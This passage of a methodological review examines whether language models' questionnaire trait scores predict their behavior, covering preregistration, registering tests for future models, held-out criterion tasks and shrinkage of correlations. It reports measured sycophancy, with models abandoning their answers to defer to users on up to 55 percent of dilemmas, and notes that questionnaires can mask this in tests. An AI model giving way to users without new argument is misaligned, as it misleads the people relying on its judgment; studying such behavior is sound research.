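For sycophancy, the link between trait scores and behavior disappeared when the questionnaire and the dilemmas were in separate conversations, apparently because answering questions about a policy made models more likely to adopt it, even though they weren't told to. Models gave way to the user on almost none of the dilemmas after questions about independent judgment, on 43 percent after questions about deferring, and on 55 percent with no questionnaire beforehand.

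Even the Big Five Inventory, which names no policy, changed the behavior. When it came earlier in the conversation, models gave way on 17 percent of the dilemmas and turned over an average of 13.2 cards instead of 8.9. Only on the implicit bias task did behavior hardly change. A developer who tested sycophancy just after any of these questionnaires would underestimate how often the model gives way in ordinary use.

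Kocielnik and colleagues compared the two kinds of conversation at matching settings. Models' ratings for the sycophancy policies were fairly consistent across the two (r = .59), but their sycophantic behavior was not (r = −.02). Behavior was almost perfectly consistent on the bias task (r = .98) and moderately consistent on the honesty task (r = .45). They infer that a link between ratings and behavior can survive separation when training has fixed the behavior, but not when the conversation shapes it.

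The honesty result supports this only for some models. The average correlation of .53 in separate conversations comes largely from Claude 4.5 Haiku, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B, which ranged from .86 to .97. Seven of the other eight models were at .15 or below.

A researcher could present Qwen3 235B as one of the most consistent models or as one whose answers predict nothing, depending on which result they reported. It was the exception in the study by Han and colleagues, with more trait-behavior links in the human direction than any other model. In the new experiment, its pooled correlation was .72 in a shared conversation and −.14 in separate ones, but its honesty correlation in separate conversations was .95. Of the 11 models, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive pooled correlation in separate conversations, and Llama's rose from .38 to .66.

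Giving the models characters to play made their ratings more consistent from one conversation to the next but did not make the ratings better predictors of behavior. With characters, the correlation between ratings and behavior in separate conversations was .09 for sycophancy and fell to .38 for honesty.

Both settings are valid. A shared conversation tests whether a model acts in line with statements still in its context, while separate conversations test whether its statements predict its behavior elsewhere. A developer needs to know the latter before releasing a model, and the stronger result in the shared conversation cannot replace that test. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate conversations for safety tests.

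### Disclosed choices and hidden ones

Most of these problems are visible only because Kocielnik and colleagues reported so much. They give both pooled correlations, the results for each model, the item wording and the checks that weaken their findings. They also explain their rule for picking the best scale and how scoring differed between the two questionnaires. Readers who disagree with a disclosed choice can often estimate what a different choice would have produced.

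Kocielnik and colleagues do not mention preregistration in their paper, its appendices or the project page. Readers therefore cannot tell when the team decided that a negative correlation on the bias task would agree with theory, or when it assigned each scale to its task. The cost estimate includes pilot runs, but the paper does not explain what these tested or whether the tasks, policies or items changed afterwards. Readers can judge the reported alternatives but not any that the team tried and left out. None of this is evidence that the team selected results.

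Disclosure also does not restore the usual meaning of a p value, because researchers still used the data to choose the scale with the largest correlation. To avoid this, they have to fix the scoring rule and three other decisions before seeing any results.

A preregistration should state the expected direction of the correlation for each task, including tasks where the researchers expect no link. For implicit bias, predicting zero and predicting a negative correlation are different hypotheses, and a result of −.59 contradicts the prediction of zero. The preregistration should also state whether each task will enter the pooled average and with which sign.

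Researchers can also choose which scale to pair with which task. A researcher who thinks that subjective norm drives sycophancy should accept its .19 as the main result and report the .47 for intention as a separate finding. If intention is the main predictor because of its place in the theory, it should be the main predictor on every task.

The preregistration should also state whether the questionnaire and the behavioral test share a conversation, because this changes both the behavior and the research question. For example, a researcher might predict that models with higher agreeableness scores will switch to the user's answer on a larger share of 52 dilemmas, in a new conversation without the questionnaire, with refusals counted as not switching. If the link appears only in a shared conversation, the researcher can report it, but the prediction has failed.

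## What does preregistration achieve when the model can be queried in advance?

A prediction this detailed limits researchers only if they write it down before they know the answer. This is easy in research on people, because the data don't exist until participants take part. With a released language model, a researcher can query the model first and register the prediction afterwards. Psychology's record therefore shows what preregistration does when it is easier to ensure that predictions come before results.

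### Plans and Registered Reports

To preregister a study, researchers upload their plan to a public registry such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework, and nobody has to approve it. A Registered Report is stricter because the researchers send their introduction and methods to a journal, which decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. The editors then can't reject the study for a null result, so the researchers gain nothing by finding a significant one.

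Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the first hypothesis tested in each of 71 Registered Reports in psychology and 152 randomly chosen ordinary articles. The results supported that hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary articles and 44 percent of the Registered Reports. Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that Registered Reports are less affected by publication bias, false positives, or both. However, researchers choose the format themselves and may prefer it for hypotheses they doubt, so the gap does not show how many of the ordinary results are false.

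Preregistration without advance review has a weaker record. A comparison of 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones found nearly the same share of positive results, 69 and 68 percent. The comparison was somewhat uneven because unregistered articles rarely make clear which tests were most important, so the researchers had to count nearly all the tests in those articles. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116.

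Researchers also often depart from their plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Two followed their plan exactly, one disclosed every deviation, 15 disclosed only some, and nine disclosed none. In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, only four papers, 28 percent of the sample, either kept to the plan or disclosed every change. A deviation can improve a study, for instance when the data violate an assumption of the planned test. But if the paper does not mention it, readers will think the researchers made the choice in advance.

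Some plans are so vague that researchers can't violate them. The plan "We will test whether agreeableness predicts sycophancy in leading language models" allows all 72 specifications in the invented example about free choices. In *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues ask the stricter question of whether a plan is specific enough for someone to carry out the study from it.

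### Human traits and life outcomes

Preregistered tests can still confirm most of the links they examine. Soto (2019), in *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?*, repeated 78 published tests of links between the Big Five and outcomes such as job performance and criminal behavior. Of these replications, 87 percent gave a significant result in the expected direction, compared with 36 percent in the 2015 replications of psychology studies in general. The links were typically 77 percent as strong as in the original studies, which suggests that selection had somewhat inflated the original estimates.

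Sample size explains part of this success. Soto (2020) surveyed more than 6,100 American adults in four samples of about 1,500 for *Do Links Between Personality and Life Outcomes Generalize?*, which reports that a sample of 1,500 has a 97.3 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .10. A study of 25 language models has a less than 10 percent chance of detecting the same correlation. The 78 links also came from a well-known review of the field, so they were better established than most new claims.

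The participants reported their own life outcomes in the same survey that measured their personality. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Most Links Between Personality Traits and Life Outcomes Are Replicable, Study Shows*, the replicated links tended to be stronger where the original study had also relied on self-reports. For a language model, the closest equivalent would be using one questionnaire to predict another, which is much easier than predicting how often the model gives way to a user.

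In his 2020 follow-up, also preregistered, Soto tested whether the links depend on who takes part and on the analysis. Of 293 links that were at least .10 in men, women or both, only 33 differed meaningfully between the sexes, and none reversed direction. But many links became much weaker once he controlled for the other four traits. The plan for a trait study should therefore state whether the analysis controls for the other traits. This matters for language models too, since their trait scores tend to rise and fall together.

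### Registering the size of each correlation

A plan can also state how large a correlation should be. Psychologists who validate a new questionnaire usually correlate it with several others and, after seeing the results, declare that they fit expectations. Austin, Crawley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence to Advance Hypothesis-Driven Scale Validation* that these psychologists often never said what they expected. Someone who expected a "moderate" correlation could accept either .25 or .50.

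They describe a more demanding approach, which Reynolds and colleagues used for a questionnaire on truthful communication. Six experts predicted its correlation with each of 32 other questionnaires, and 525 people then filled in all of them. Three of the results were:

| Other questionnaire | Predicted correlation | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .58 | .61 |
| Openness | .10 | .00 |
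| Bullshitting | −.48 | −.45 |

The prediction for openness is as useful as the other two. If the new questionnaire had correlated at .40 with openness, it would probably have measured something besides truthfulness.

There are two ways to score such predictions. One is to correlate the predicted values with the actual ones, which gave .96 for the experts' predictions about truthful communication. This correlation can be high even if the predicted sizes are wrong. For example, predictions of .60, .30 and 0 would correlate perfectly with results of .20, .10 and 0. The other way is to take the difference between prediction and result for each criterion. Austin and colleagues recommend this when there are only a few criteria, as there are in most studies of language models.

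Experts are often reluctant to give numerical predictions, so Austin and colleagues also asked ChatGPT and Gemini for them. On eight of the nine scales they examined, the chatbots predicted the pattern about as well as the experts did. For truthful communication, however, ChatGPT's predictions were significantly less accurate than the experts' on 66 percent of the criteria.

An exact prediction is of little use if the sample is too small to rule it out. With 25 models, a correlation of .20 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −.21 to .55, so it would be compatible with a prediction of either zero or .50.

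### What a time stamp cannot prove

The time stamp on a preregistration shows when a researcher uploaded the plan, but not what results they had already seen. A researcher studying language models could try 72 specifications in private, register the one with the strongest correlation and run it again the next day. To do the same in a study of people, they would have to recruit and pay participants in secret.

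It can also happen without any intention to cheat, because researchers may notice the scores while they are trying out their prompts.

The second run offers little protection if it uses the same models. Suppose that no link exists in general, but that the private run of 25 models happened to give a correlation of .50. Suppose also that the measures are as repeatable as in the earlier example with 12 models, with an intraclass correlation of .9 for the trait score and .8 for the behavior. The expected correlation in the registered run is then

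.50 × .9 × .8 = .36

By a rough calculation, about 40 percent of such reruns would be significant, instead of 5 percent. Averaging over more runs is normally good practice, but here it raises that share because it removes random variation within each model, so the chance pattern among these 25 models reappears more reliably.

The text-labeling study by Baumann and colleagues shows that a researcher who privately tries different models and prompts could nearly always find a combination that produces a false positive, as described earlier. Some combination could also hide a real difference in 98.1 percent of cases and reverse it in 68.3 percent.

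Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers preregister the model, prompt and settings, and report every combination they tested. This would deal with researchers choosing a combination for its result, but reasonable combinations often lead to wrong conclusions even when nobody has selected them that way. Baumann and colleagues estimated that this happens for about 31 percent of hypotheses with the best models in the study and 50 percent with small ones. Missed effects were more common than false positives.

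A researcher who honestly registers one model and one prompt still runs this risk, and better prompts would hardly reduce it. The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1 percent of the explained variation in errors, while the labeling task accounted for 21 percent. If a trait study relies on an LLM judge, its plan should therefore include a check against human ratings. Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels alone often controlled false positives better than 100,000 model labels.

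### Registering for the next model

Thomas and colleagues proposed a way around the private search in June 2026. The researcher commits to testing a model that is not out yet:

1. Try out the prompts, settings and scoring on existing models until the procedure works.
2. Register the whole procedure, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait until the first eligible model comes out.
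4. Run the registered procedure on that model.

The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new model qualifies. It can name model families and set limits on price, benchmark scores or the share of unusable answers. It should also cover the arrival of an entirely new family.

Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two labeling tasks with known answers. In the first, models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the correct share of AI-written reviews was presumably zero. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The later day had fewer calories in about half the pairs.

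They ran both tasks on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, in 11 configurations each. Some configurations changed only technical settings, such as the temperature or the number of items per prompt. Others nudged the model toward the desired answer, for instance by describing the later day as a follow-up on which people might have switched to healthier food. A configuration counted as producing a false effect if the model labeled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the later day in at least 53 percent of the pairs.

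Let H(m, c) be 1 if configuration c produces a false effect on model m, and 0 if it does not. The mitigation rate is the share of false effects that are gone on the next model:

mitigation rate = #{(m, c): H(m, c) = 1 and H(next model, c) = 0} / #{(m, c): H(m, c) = 1 and a next model exists}

| Test | False effects | Gone on the next model | Mitigation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% |
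| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% |
| Registered run, both tasks | 7 | 6 | 85.7% |

The first two rows cover all 20 models, most of which were already out when Thomas and colleagues registered their plan on March 25, 2026. Only the third row tests the plan, and its seven cases are also counted in the first two rows. The first eligible model was Grok 4.20, which xAI released six days after the registration. Seven configurations had produced false effects on GPT-5.4, the model before it, and only one did so again on Grok 4.20.

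Even this registered test left open a small choice, whether to include GPT-5.4. The model had come out shortly before the registration and was not on the registered list of pilot models. Thomas and colleagues added it later and disclosed this. The choice did not affect the conclusion. Without GPT-5.4, the comparison would have been with GPT-5.3, and all five of its false effects would have disappeared on Grok 4.20.

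### How much the protocol prevents

The figure for the food diaries probably overstates the benefit. A model that answered at random would pick the later day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31 percent of the time. Thomas and colleagues calculate that a statistically significant result would require 59 percent, and only two of the 44 false effects reached that. Many of the others were probably small chance deviations, which would tend to disappear on another model anyway.

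The false effects in the peer reviews look more systematic. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, labeled 11 to 13 percent of the reviews as AI-written when it received ten at a time. In the peer reviews, 26 percent of the false effects carried over to the next model, while about 12 percent of all usable combinations of model and configuration produced a false effect. A configuration that produced a false effect with one model was therefore about twice as likely as an average one to produce one with the next.

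Thomas and colleagues attribute preregistration's protection mainly to the commitment. A researcher who waits for a new model can start searching again once it is released. Four of the six models released after their registration showed a false effect in at least one configuration.

A researcher who knows the protocol could try to register a configuration whose false effect will survive. Thomas and colleagues simulated two such strategies: choosing the configuration with the largest false effect on the latest model, or the one that had produced false effects on the most models so far. At least 60 percent of the false effects still disappeared. When they analyzed each company's models separately, at least 50 percent disappeared, though some of these figures are based on very few cases.

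Someone could also register many plans and publish only the one that worked. Registries make this harder. AsPredicted blocks nearly identical plans, and the Open Science Framework eventually makes every registration public.

Early access to models is a more serious problem. Grok 4.20 came out six days after the registration, so xAI had presumably been running it for some time. The protocol does little to restrain a company's own researchers, or outsiders who test models before release, even though developers have the most to gain from a questionnaire that could replace behavioral tests. A registration should exclude any model that a member of the team can already use.

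To check whether the protocol also made real effects disappear, Thomas and colleagues resampled the food diaries so that the later day had fewer calories in 55 to 95 percent of the pairs. When one model detected the effect, the next model detected it about as often as the first model did when tested again. Waiting for a new model therefore did not measurably reduce statistical power.

Waiting for the next eligible model takes time, though not much for a labeling study. From a random day in the period examined, the average wait was 14.5 days and the median was 10.3.

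### Waiting for enough models

A labeling study needs only one new model, because its observations are the texts, but a correlation across models needs dozens. The 20 models that Thomas and colleagues used came out over 293 days, or one every 15.4 days on average. At that rate, with a 14.5-day wait for the first model, collecting 20 new models would take about 307 days. Collecting the 194 needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .20 would take more than eight years.

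Even then, 20 models from four companies would provide less information than 20 independent models. If the product of the two intraclass correlations is .5, as in the earlier example with three developers, Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of about 7. Some new models also fail to give usable answers; Gemini 3 Pro produced none in either task.

A broader rule for which models to include would shorten the wait. Thomas and colleagues excluded small models and considered only four companies, but a trait study could include small models and models from many other developers. A researcher could also register a link within a single model, for example across 275 characters, and test it on the next release. That would take only a couple of weeks, but it would test whether the link holds within a model rather than across models. Kocielnik and colleagues found that within-model correlations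 varied widely from model to model, so a result from one new model would be weak evidence about the next.

Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol only on labeling tasks with two possible answers, so it isn't yet known whether it works as well for trait studies. It should work well against chance correlations, since a pattern that arose by chance among 25 old models is unlikely to recur among new ones. But it can't remove a flaw in the study's procedure. For example, if the questionnaire and the dilemmas are given in the same conversation, the questions can influence the behavior of new models just as they did with old ones.

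### Registering in stages

Researchers cannot plan every detail of a study before trying anything out, so Lin suggests registering in two stages. Researchers first register how they will develop and validate the questionnaire. Once it works, they add the final protocol to the registration and only then collect the data for the main test.

This lets researchers adjust prompts openly, but it does not stop them from searching privately, because they have access to the same models throughout. The two proposals fit together well, since the first stage could use existing models and the second could commit the researcher to models that have not yet been released.

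Lin also wants the plan to limit the number of confirmatory tests. The researcher names one or a few main tests and corrects for their number, for instance with the Holm procedure. The procedure compares the smallest of k p values with .05/k, the next smallest with .05/(k − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p value above its threshold. With three tests, the thresholds are .017, .025 and .05. All other analyses are exploratory, and the researcher should also report the prompts they tried and abandoned.

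The plan should also include a rule for when to stop collecting data. Lin gives the example of repeating the questionnaire until the 95 percent confidence interval for a model's average score extends no more than 0.2 points in either direction. This avoids the problem that Simmons and colleagues demonstrated, because the decision to stop does not depend on whether the result is significant. A margin of 0.2 is too wide for comparing models, though, because their agreeableness scores can differ by less than that. A trait study would need a margin of perhaps 0.02 or 0.03.

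Lin would let researchers depart from the plan if they find a mistake in it, as long as they explain why and report the original analysis next to the new one. They should also record the exact version of each model and the date of testing, since companies sometimes change a model without changing its name.

### Objections from language technology

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have debated whether to preregister their studies. Van Miltenburg and colleagues argued for it in 2021 as a way to separate hypothesis tests from exploration, discourage fishing and HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known), give null results a fair chance and reduce the rush to publish first. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux replied in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) with a dialogue between two invented philosophers, one for preregistration and one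 against.

One objection is that much good work in the field starts without a hypothesis. The skeptic's example is a 2019 study of a multilingual model, which found that knowledge learned in one language transferred to others, even those with a different script, and transferred best between languages with similar grammar. The skeptic doubts that anyone could have predicted all this. The other philosopher answers that such work is exploratory and need not be preregistered. That seems right, and researchers who study traits can also explore freely as long as they do not present their results as a test.

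The skeptic also points out that researchers can explore before they register. Few papers in the field introduce new data, so researchers can rarely write a plan before the data are collected. This is the same problem as the private search, and the next-model protocol at least partly solves it.

The skeptic also objects that null results should be held to a higher standard, because one setting is enough to show that a technique can improve a system, while showing that it never helps would require trying every setting. This is reasonable for claims that something can work. But the claim that agreeable models are more sycophantic is about models in general, so one favorable specification does not establish it and a well-powered null result counts against it.

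Søgaard and colleagues worry that preregistration could even increase p-hacking, because people who have publicly committed to a prediction may want to defend it. They also think the field can tolerate errors, since experiments are quick and others soon correct mistakes. But repeating an experiment exactly does not correct a result that someone obtained by selecting the configuration.

They propose requiring preregistration only for confirmatory research in areas where a false positive could do serious harm, such as medical or legal decision support. Under this rule, a researcher who is just curious about models' personalities would not have to preregister, but a company that wants to use a questionnaire to decide whether a model is safe to release probably should.

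### A sample registration

Thomas and colleagues provide a template based on AsPredicted's questions. The invented registration below adapts it for a test of whether agreeableness scores predict sycophancy across models.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data collected yet? | No. The eligible models are not out, and no team member has early access to them. The team has tried the procedure on 12 older models and attaches all the results, including those from abandoned prompts. |
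| Hypothesis | Models with higher agreeableness scores have higher sycophancy rates. The correlation is at least .50, the smallest that would make the questionnaire a useful substitute for the dilemmas. |
| Eligible models | General-purpose chat models from an attached list of 30 developers, released after this registration and available to the public. No more than two models per developer, in order of release. |
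| Trait score | The average of the nine agreeableness items in the Big Five Inventory, after reverse-scoring four of them. The team asks each item ten times with the answers in each order. |
| Behavior | The share of 52 moral dilemmas on which the model switches to the user's answer, averaged over five runs. A refusal after the user's remark counts as not switching. |
| Conditions | The attached prompts, no system prompt and the developer's default temperature. Every item and every dilemma starts a new conversation. The team tests each model within 14 days of its release. |
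| Analysis | One correlation without control variables, calculated once, after the last model. The confidence interval treats the 40 models as 27. Above .38, the result supports a link. Below .15, it rules out a correlation of .50. Anything in between is inconclusive. |
| Exclusions | The team repeats an unreadable reply once and then treats it as missing. If a model gives fewer than 15 valid answers out of 20 to any item, or no valid first answer to more than five dilemmas, the next eligible model replaces it. |
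| Sample size | The first 40 eligible models. If fewer than 40 appear within 18 months, the team publishes the data without a test. |
| Other | Analyses of the other four traits, of model size and of switches without a user's remark are exploratory. The team reports every deviation along with the original analysis. |

With two models per developer and an assumed product of .5 for the intraclass correlations, Kish's formula gives 40 / (1 + .5) ≈ 27. The assumption may be wrong, but because it is part of the plan, the team can't adjust it to make the result significant.

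This study has about a 77 percent chance of supporting a link if the true correlation is .50, but only about a 17 percent chance if it is .20, the size one might expect from research on people. The plan therefore suits a developer who wants to know whether the questionnaire can replace the dilemmas, but is much less suited to a psychologist who wants to know whether any link exists. Each model needs 180 queries for the questionnaire and 520 for the dilemmas, for a total of 28,000 across all models, so nearly all the time is spent waiting for models to respond.

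## What does a held-out criterion task add?

The team in the sample registration tests unreleased models, but it measures sycophancy with 52 dilemmas it has already tried on 12 older models. If it chose the dilemmas because they gave the strongest correlation in those trials, a successful test would show only that agreeableness scores predict answers to these dilemmas. To find out whether the scores predict sycophancy more generally, the team needs a task that it did not use to develop its procedure.

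A held-out criterion task is one that researchers did not use in choosing the questionnaire, prompts, scoring rules or models. If they see how models behave on a task and then reword a questionnaire item, they have used the task, even if they never calculated a correlation. An old task can qualify, but only if the team did not know how the models behave on it.

### Holding out runs, items, models or tasks

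Researchers can also hold out other parts of a study, and each answers a different question.

| Held out | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Runs | Whether the same models give the same answers again |
| Items | Whether the trait score depends on particular questions |
| Models | Whether the result was a chance pattern among the models studied |
| Criterion tasks | Whether the score predicts behavior that the researchers did not develop it on |

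Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about things chatbots do, such as declining requests or adding disclaimers. The 25 models answered each item 30 times. Contreras used runs 1 to 15 to find groups of items that rise and fall together, which gave five traits, and runs 16 to 30 to check them. Trait scores from the two halves correlated at .965 or higher. Both halves are answers to the same items, so this correlation doesn't test whether the scores predict behavior on a separate task.

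Agreement between the two halves shows that the scores are stable, but not that they predict behavior, because both halves consist of questionnaire answers from the same 25 models. When people rated the models' replies to ordinary requests, the ratings correlated with the trait scores at an average of only .09.

Sixty of the items in the same study described a situation and asked the model to choose one of four responses. The models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on plain statements about the same tendencies (average r = −.07), so the scores depended on the kind of item, even though they were stable across runs. Contreras also repeated the analysis, leaving out one developer's models each time. At least 90 percent of the items stayed with their original trait each time, though the verbosity trait changed considerably without OpenAI's four models.

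### Why preregistration is not enough

Researchers can register a task that they already know will give the result they want. Testing on the next model to be released protects against chance patterns among older models, but a real link may still hold for only one task.

Kocielnik and colleagues found a correlation of .67 on their honesty task and .22 on the card game when the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation. A researcher who had seen these results could preregister a positive link on the honesty task, test it on new models and quite possibly confirm it. The paper could then report that models' self-descriptions predict their behavior without mentioning the card game, even though the study was properly preregistered. Kocielnik and colleagues warn that a link on one task may not carry over to another.

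A model's behavior on one type of task often doesn't carry over to another, even when no questionnaire is involved. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, examined records of 80 models at work on 12 types of task, including software engineering and customer dialogue. They measured 318 features of behavior, such as how often a model states a plan. Of these, 179 were repeatable when the same model did the same type of task. Only 118 of those were also consistent across types of task, even though a correlation of just .30 was enough to count as consistent.

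Researchers cannot choose a held-out task for its result if other people write it and the researchers open it only once. Researchers who write their own task can build in the expected answer without meaning to. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) calculated three measures from the internal activity and output probabilities of eight models. Only one of nine correlations with scores on existing benchmarks was significant. The researchers then designed two tasks to target the properties they had measured, and scores on these tasks correlated significantly with the corresponding measures. These correlations help illustrate what the measures mean, but they are weak evidence that the measures predict anything else.

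### A design with two teams

Lin recommends a simple version of this for studies that use a language model to label texts. Researchers refine the prompt on one set of texts and then test the final prompt on another. Lin lists prompts that fit only the texts used to develop them, and reports of only the best performance, as common failures. In a trait study, the same idea can apply to whole tasks:

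1. **Define the behavior.** Both teams agree on a written definition. For sycophancy, it could be "moving toward the user's position when the user has given no new information or argument". The definition also states which situations count.
2. **Develop the procedure.** The first team tries out questionnaires, prompts and scoring rules on several tasks. It can explore as much as it likes.
3. **Freeze it.** The first team registers the questionnaire, the prompts, the rule for choosing models and the analysis. It then collects the trait scores and deposits them where the second team cannot see them.
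4. **Write new tasks.** The second team works from the definition alone, without seeing the first team's tasks or results. It tries its tasks on models outside the sample to make sure that behavior varies, and it fixes a scoring rule for each task.
5. **Estimate the link once.** The teams run the new tasks on the sample and report the result for every task, including those that show no link.

The second team must not know the trait scores, because it could otherwise write tasks on which the high-scoring models are known to give in. Checking any LLM judge's ratings against people's is also important here. In Contreras's study, self-reported responsiveness correlated at .53 with LLM judges' ratings but only .18 with people's, so a researcher who relied on the judges alone would have found a substantial link.

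### An invented example of shrinkage

Suppose 80 models are available, and the first team gets a random half. It develops its procedure on three tasks: moral dilemmas, opinions that end in an appeal for agreement, and weak essays that need honest feedback. It keeps the version with the highest average correlation (.45) between agreeableness and sycophancy.

The second team writes six new tasks. On the other 40 models, the correlations for these tasks are .31, .28, .22, .20, .05 and −.04. Their average, .17, is the main result. The teams also run the remaining combinations of models and tasks to help interpret it.

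| | Three development tasks | Six new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First 40 models | .45 | .22 |
| Other 40 models | .33 | .17 |

In the first column, the tasks stay the same and the models change. The drop from .45 to .33 suggests that the first team partly fitted its procedure to chance patterns among its own models. If the team had held out only models, it would have reported .33.

In the bottom row, the models stay the same and the tasks change. Some of the drop from .33 to .17 may come from noisier measurement. If the outcomes have a reliability of .8 on the development tasks and .6 on the new ones, the formula for random error predicts a correlation of

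.33 × √(.6 / .8) ≈ .29

on the new tasks, even if the underlying link is equally strong. Noise would then explain about .04 of the drop. The other .12 could be chance, or it could mean that the questionnaire partly predicts something peculiar to the development tasks, such as a willingness to change a yes-or-no answer.

If the outcomes on the six tasks correlate at about .3 with one another, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average correlation of .17 runs from roughly −.04 to .36. The teams can therefore rule out the development result of .45, but not zero. If they had used a single new task and found the same correlation of .17, the interval would have run from −.15 to .46, and they could not have ruled out either value.

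The teams should report .17 as their estimate of the link. Averaging it with .45 would bring back the selection they worked to remove. At .17, the trait score accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in sycophancy, compared with 20 percent at .45, so a developer could not use the questionnaire in place of behavioral tests.

Some shrinkage is normal and does not suggest dishonesty. The links in Soto's replications typically kept 77 percent of their original strength, compared with 38 percent here. If there were no drop, the teams should check whether the new tasks are really new, since six reworded sets of moral dilemmas would test very little.

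### From one task to behavior in general

A single held-out task supports a claim only about that task. In *The generalizability crisis*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni argues that researchers routinely claim much more. Their statistics treat participants as a random sample and account for the chance that other people would have responded differently. Few researchers treat tasks as a sample too, although they clearly mean their conclusions to apply to other tasks. Yarkoni argues that ignoring the variation between tasks can dramatically inflate false-positive rates.

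To treat tasks as a random sample, suppose that the true link varies from task to task with a standard deviation of τ. If a study uses k tasks, the standard error of the average link is

√(τ²/k + v)

where v is the error that comes from having a limited number of models. Adding models reduces v but leaves τ²/k unchanged. If τ is .20 and there is only one task, the standard error cannot fall below .20, even with a thousand models. With 16 tasks, the part due to tasks falls to .05.

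The narrow confidence interval around Kocielnik and colleagues' pooled correlation of .25 describes only the four tasks they used. If one treats those tasks as a random sample of behaviors, a rough calculation from their best-known correlations (.67, .47, .22 and −.59) gives an interval of −.67 to .85 for the average correlation between trait scores and behavior. Without the implicit-bias task, the interval is still −.21 to .85. Four tasks can show that the correlation differs between behaviors, but they provide very little information about its average.

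Even these wide intervals understate the uncertainty, because researchers choose tasks that are well known or easy to score instead of sampling at random from all possible tasks. The second team could come closer to a random sample by listing the topics, kinds of pressure and reply formats that the definition covers, and drawing combinations at random. One draw might be a medical question, a user who claims expertise and a free-text reply.

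### How a held-out task wears out

After the first test, the first team will want to improve its questionnaire and try again on the same six tasks. If it does, the tasks are no longer held out. Suppose it tries ten independent versions on 40 models when trait scores have no link to behavior. The best of the ten correlations will average about .25. The average is lower if the versions resemble one another, but picking the best one still inflates the correlation.

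Machine learning researchers know this problem from reusing test data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated it with pure noise. They generated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by coin flip, and set half the cases aside. A simulated analyst looked for numbers that correlated with the label, kept those whose correlation had the same sign in both halves, and combined 500 of them into a rule for guessing the label. The rule guessed correctly more than 63 percent of the time in both halves, although its true accuracy was 50 percent. Its score on the held-out half was too high because the analyst had used that half both to choose the numbers and to test the rule.

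Dwork and colleagues also built Thresholdout, a program that lets analysts reuse held-out data safely. The analyst sees only the program's answers, never the held-out data. When the analyst asks how accurate a rule is, the program compares the rule's accuracy in the analyst's half of the data with its accuracy in the held-out half. If the two figures are close, it returns the one from the analyst's half, which reveals almost nothing new. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering. In the experiment with pure noise, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

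Thresholdout needs far more data than a trait study has. Its guarantee of an error of at most e, with a failure probability of β, requires at least ln(6/β)/e² independent held-out observations. With e = .1 and β = .05 that is about 480, and the full requirement is much higher. A trait study may have 40 models, many of them from the same developers. According to Dwork and colleagues, the only known safe approach before Thresholdout was to collect new held-out data each time, and trait researchers still have to do that. For instance, they could write 12 tasks, use six to test the first version of the questionnaire and save six for the second.

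### The closest existing studies

No trait study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have developed a questionnaire on some tasks and then tested it once on new tasks written by other people. Han and colleagues used five behavioral tasks and Kocielnik and colleagues used four, but neither team describes holding any out.

Contreras's study comes closer. Contreras selected questionnaire items by how well they correlated with one another, without regard to whether they predicted behavior, so item selection cannot have inflated the average correlation of .09 between trait scores and behavior. But the behavioral test used 20 requests from an earlier pool, written for the 12 tendencies that had guided the questionnaire. Contreras assigned these requests to the five traits after finding those traits, so some may fit their trait badly, which could have weakened the correlation. The models did differ visibly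 in their behavior, since people's ratings correlated with those of LLM judges at an average of .51.

Of these researchers, only Zhao and colleagues left out whole tasks. They used records from 21 public benchmarks, grouped the 79 most consistent features into six behavioral factors, and repeated the analysis without each of the 12 types of task in turn. The least stable factor was a tendency to use words such as "never" and "always". Repeating the analysis this way tests whether the factors depend on particular tasks, but not whether a questionnaire predicts behavior on a new task.

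The correlations between the factors and the models' Big Five scores averaged .11 in absolute size. The reported p values imply that about 65 models had both kinds of data, and with that many models, chance alone would produce an average of about .10. However, the correlation of .07 between extraversion and the "energetic" factor has a confidence interval of roughly −.18 to .31, which does not quite rule out a correlation of .30, the figure Zhao and colleagues give for people.

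The main finding in both studies was a weak link or none. A held-out task matters less for such a result because its purpose is to catch links that selection has inflated.

### Objections

If a link disappears on new tasks, its defenders can argue, sometimes correctly, that the tasks measure something else. Zhao and colleagues matched agreeableness to a factor based on words such as "we", "please" and "thanks", and the correlation was −.20 (p = .11). This may mean that agreeable self-descriptions do not carry over into behavior, or that polite wording is a poor measure of agreeableness in an agent that is repairing software. Song and colleagues note that studies of models often use behavioral items whose connection to the trait nobody has independently validated.

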